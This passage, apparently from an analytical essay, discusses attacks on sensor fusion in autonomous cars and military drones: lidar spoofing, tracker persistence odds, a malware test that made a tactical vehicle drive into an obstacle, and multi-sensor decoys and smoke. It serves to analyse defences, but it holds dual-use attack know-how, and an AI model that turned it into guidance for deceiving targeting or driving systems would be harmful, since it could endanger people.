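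*SoK* gives the example of a false car created by lidar spoofing. The false car would have to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, and spoofing is hardest at that range. A moving false car farther away might work better. If it persists long enough for the software to track it and predict that it will cut in front, the vehicle may brake even though the false points never come near it.

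Persistence is difficult. Suppose that a false object appears in 80% of frames, that the frames are independent, and that the tracker needs six in a row. The chance that any given six frames will do is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Real frames are not independent, so an attacker with a steady aim could have a much higher chance of success. Many trackers also tolerate a few gaps in detection, which helps an attacker create a false object but makes it harder to hide a real one.

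Ordinary design choices can also stop an attack. Researchers found that objects placed around a parked car could make prediction software expect the car to pull out. *SoK* points out that Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, may not predict movement for an object that is hardly moving, in which case the attack would fail.

Later stages can also magnify an error. In one of *SoK*'s demonstrations, delaying the lidar data by one second made the fusion software miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Both sensors' data were accurate but no longer matched in time.

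In a military system, the last stage might be a decision to fire. A false truck that appears in only one frame will rarely reach that stage, though it may still waste an analyst's time.

### What changes in military use

The published test closest to a military one used a digital attack. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put malware in the lidar of a tactical autonomous vehicle, with technical support from the manufacturer, then activated the malware with a light signal from about 100 feet away. The vehicle was running its normal driving software. When the malware deleted an obstacle from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into it, although its cameras were working properly. Hallyburton and Pajic think the software relied heavily on lidar to locate obstacles. They did not test whether false laser pulses from outside could have the same effect.

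Most of the other evidence comes from cars, whose sensors sit close together and look at the same stretch of road. The lidar on the Uber vehicle had a range of just over 100 metres, whereas Zhang and colleagues consider an aircraft 250 kilometres from its target. At such distances, the radar image and the photograph may come from different aircraft at different times. A truck moving at 30 miles per hour covers about 800 metres in a minute. If the two images are a minute apart and several trucks are on the road, the software may be unable to match each radar echo to the right truck, so a mismatch between the images is weak evidence of deception.

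Cheap drones have tighter limits on cost, weight and power, so many may carry only an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one, like the drone in DARPA's SABER tests. With only two sensors, a drone can't settle disagreements by majority vote. If each sensor independently misses 10% of objects, a drone that requires both to detect an object misses 19%, while one that accepts a detection from either misses 1% but reports many more false objects. A drone with one camera can still compare frames over time and, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, run its detector at several image sizes. This may expose a printed patch but not a dummy tank that looks right at every size.

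Sending every disagreement to a person would avoid some of these problems, but there may not be time. With the three sensors from the earlier example, at least one disagrees with the others on 27% of real objects. If an area contains 1,000 vehicles and each check takes 30 seconds, an analyst needs two and a quarter hours to check the 270 disagreements. By then, many of the vehicles will have moved. An attack drone in its final dive has only seconds, so its designers have to decide in advance which sensor it will rely on.

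Military opponents are also better placed to attack several sensors at once. Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that could deceive both a car's camera and its lidar, partly because separate attacks would cost more and need precise timing. The crew of a parked launcher avoids that problem because it can put up a net, set out reflectors and switch off the radio hours before an aircraft arrives. None of this requires calculations about the enemy's software. Smoke is even simpler, because enough of it can block both cameras and lidar, which depend on light. Radar waves mostly pass through it.

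Decoys can work against several sensors too. Inflatable launchers that are heated and reflect radar already exist, and a radio transmitter could add a third signature. Comparing the sensors' readings would not expose such a dummy, because the readings would match. Zhang and colleagues claim only that fusion can make deception much more difficult and expensive, not that it would stop a determined opponent. A dummy with three signatures costs more than a painted silhouette, but it may still cost far less than the missile fired at it.
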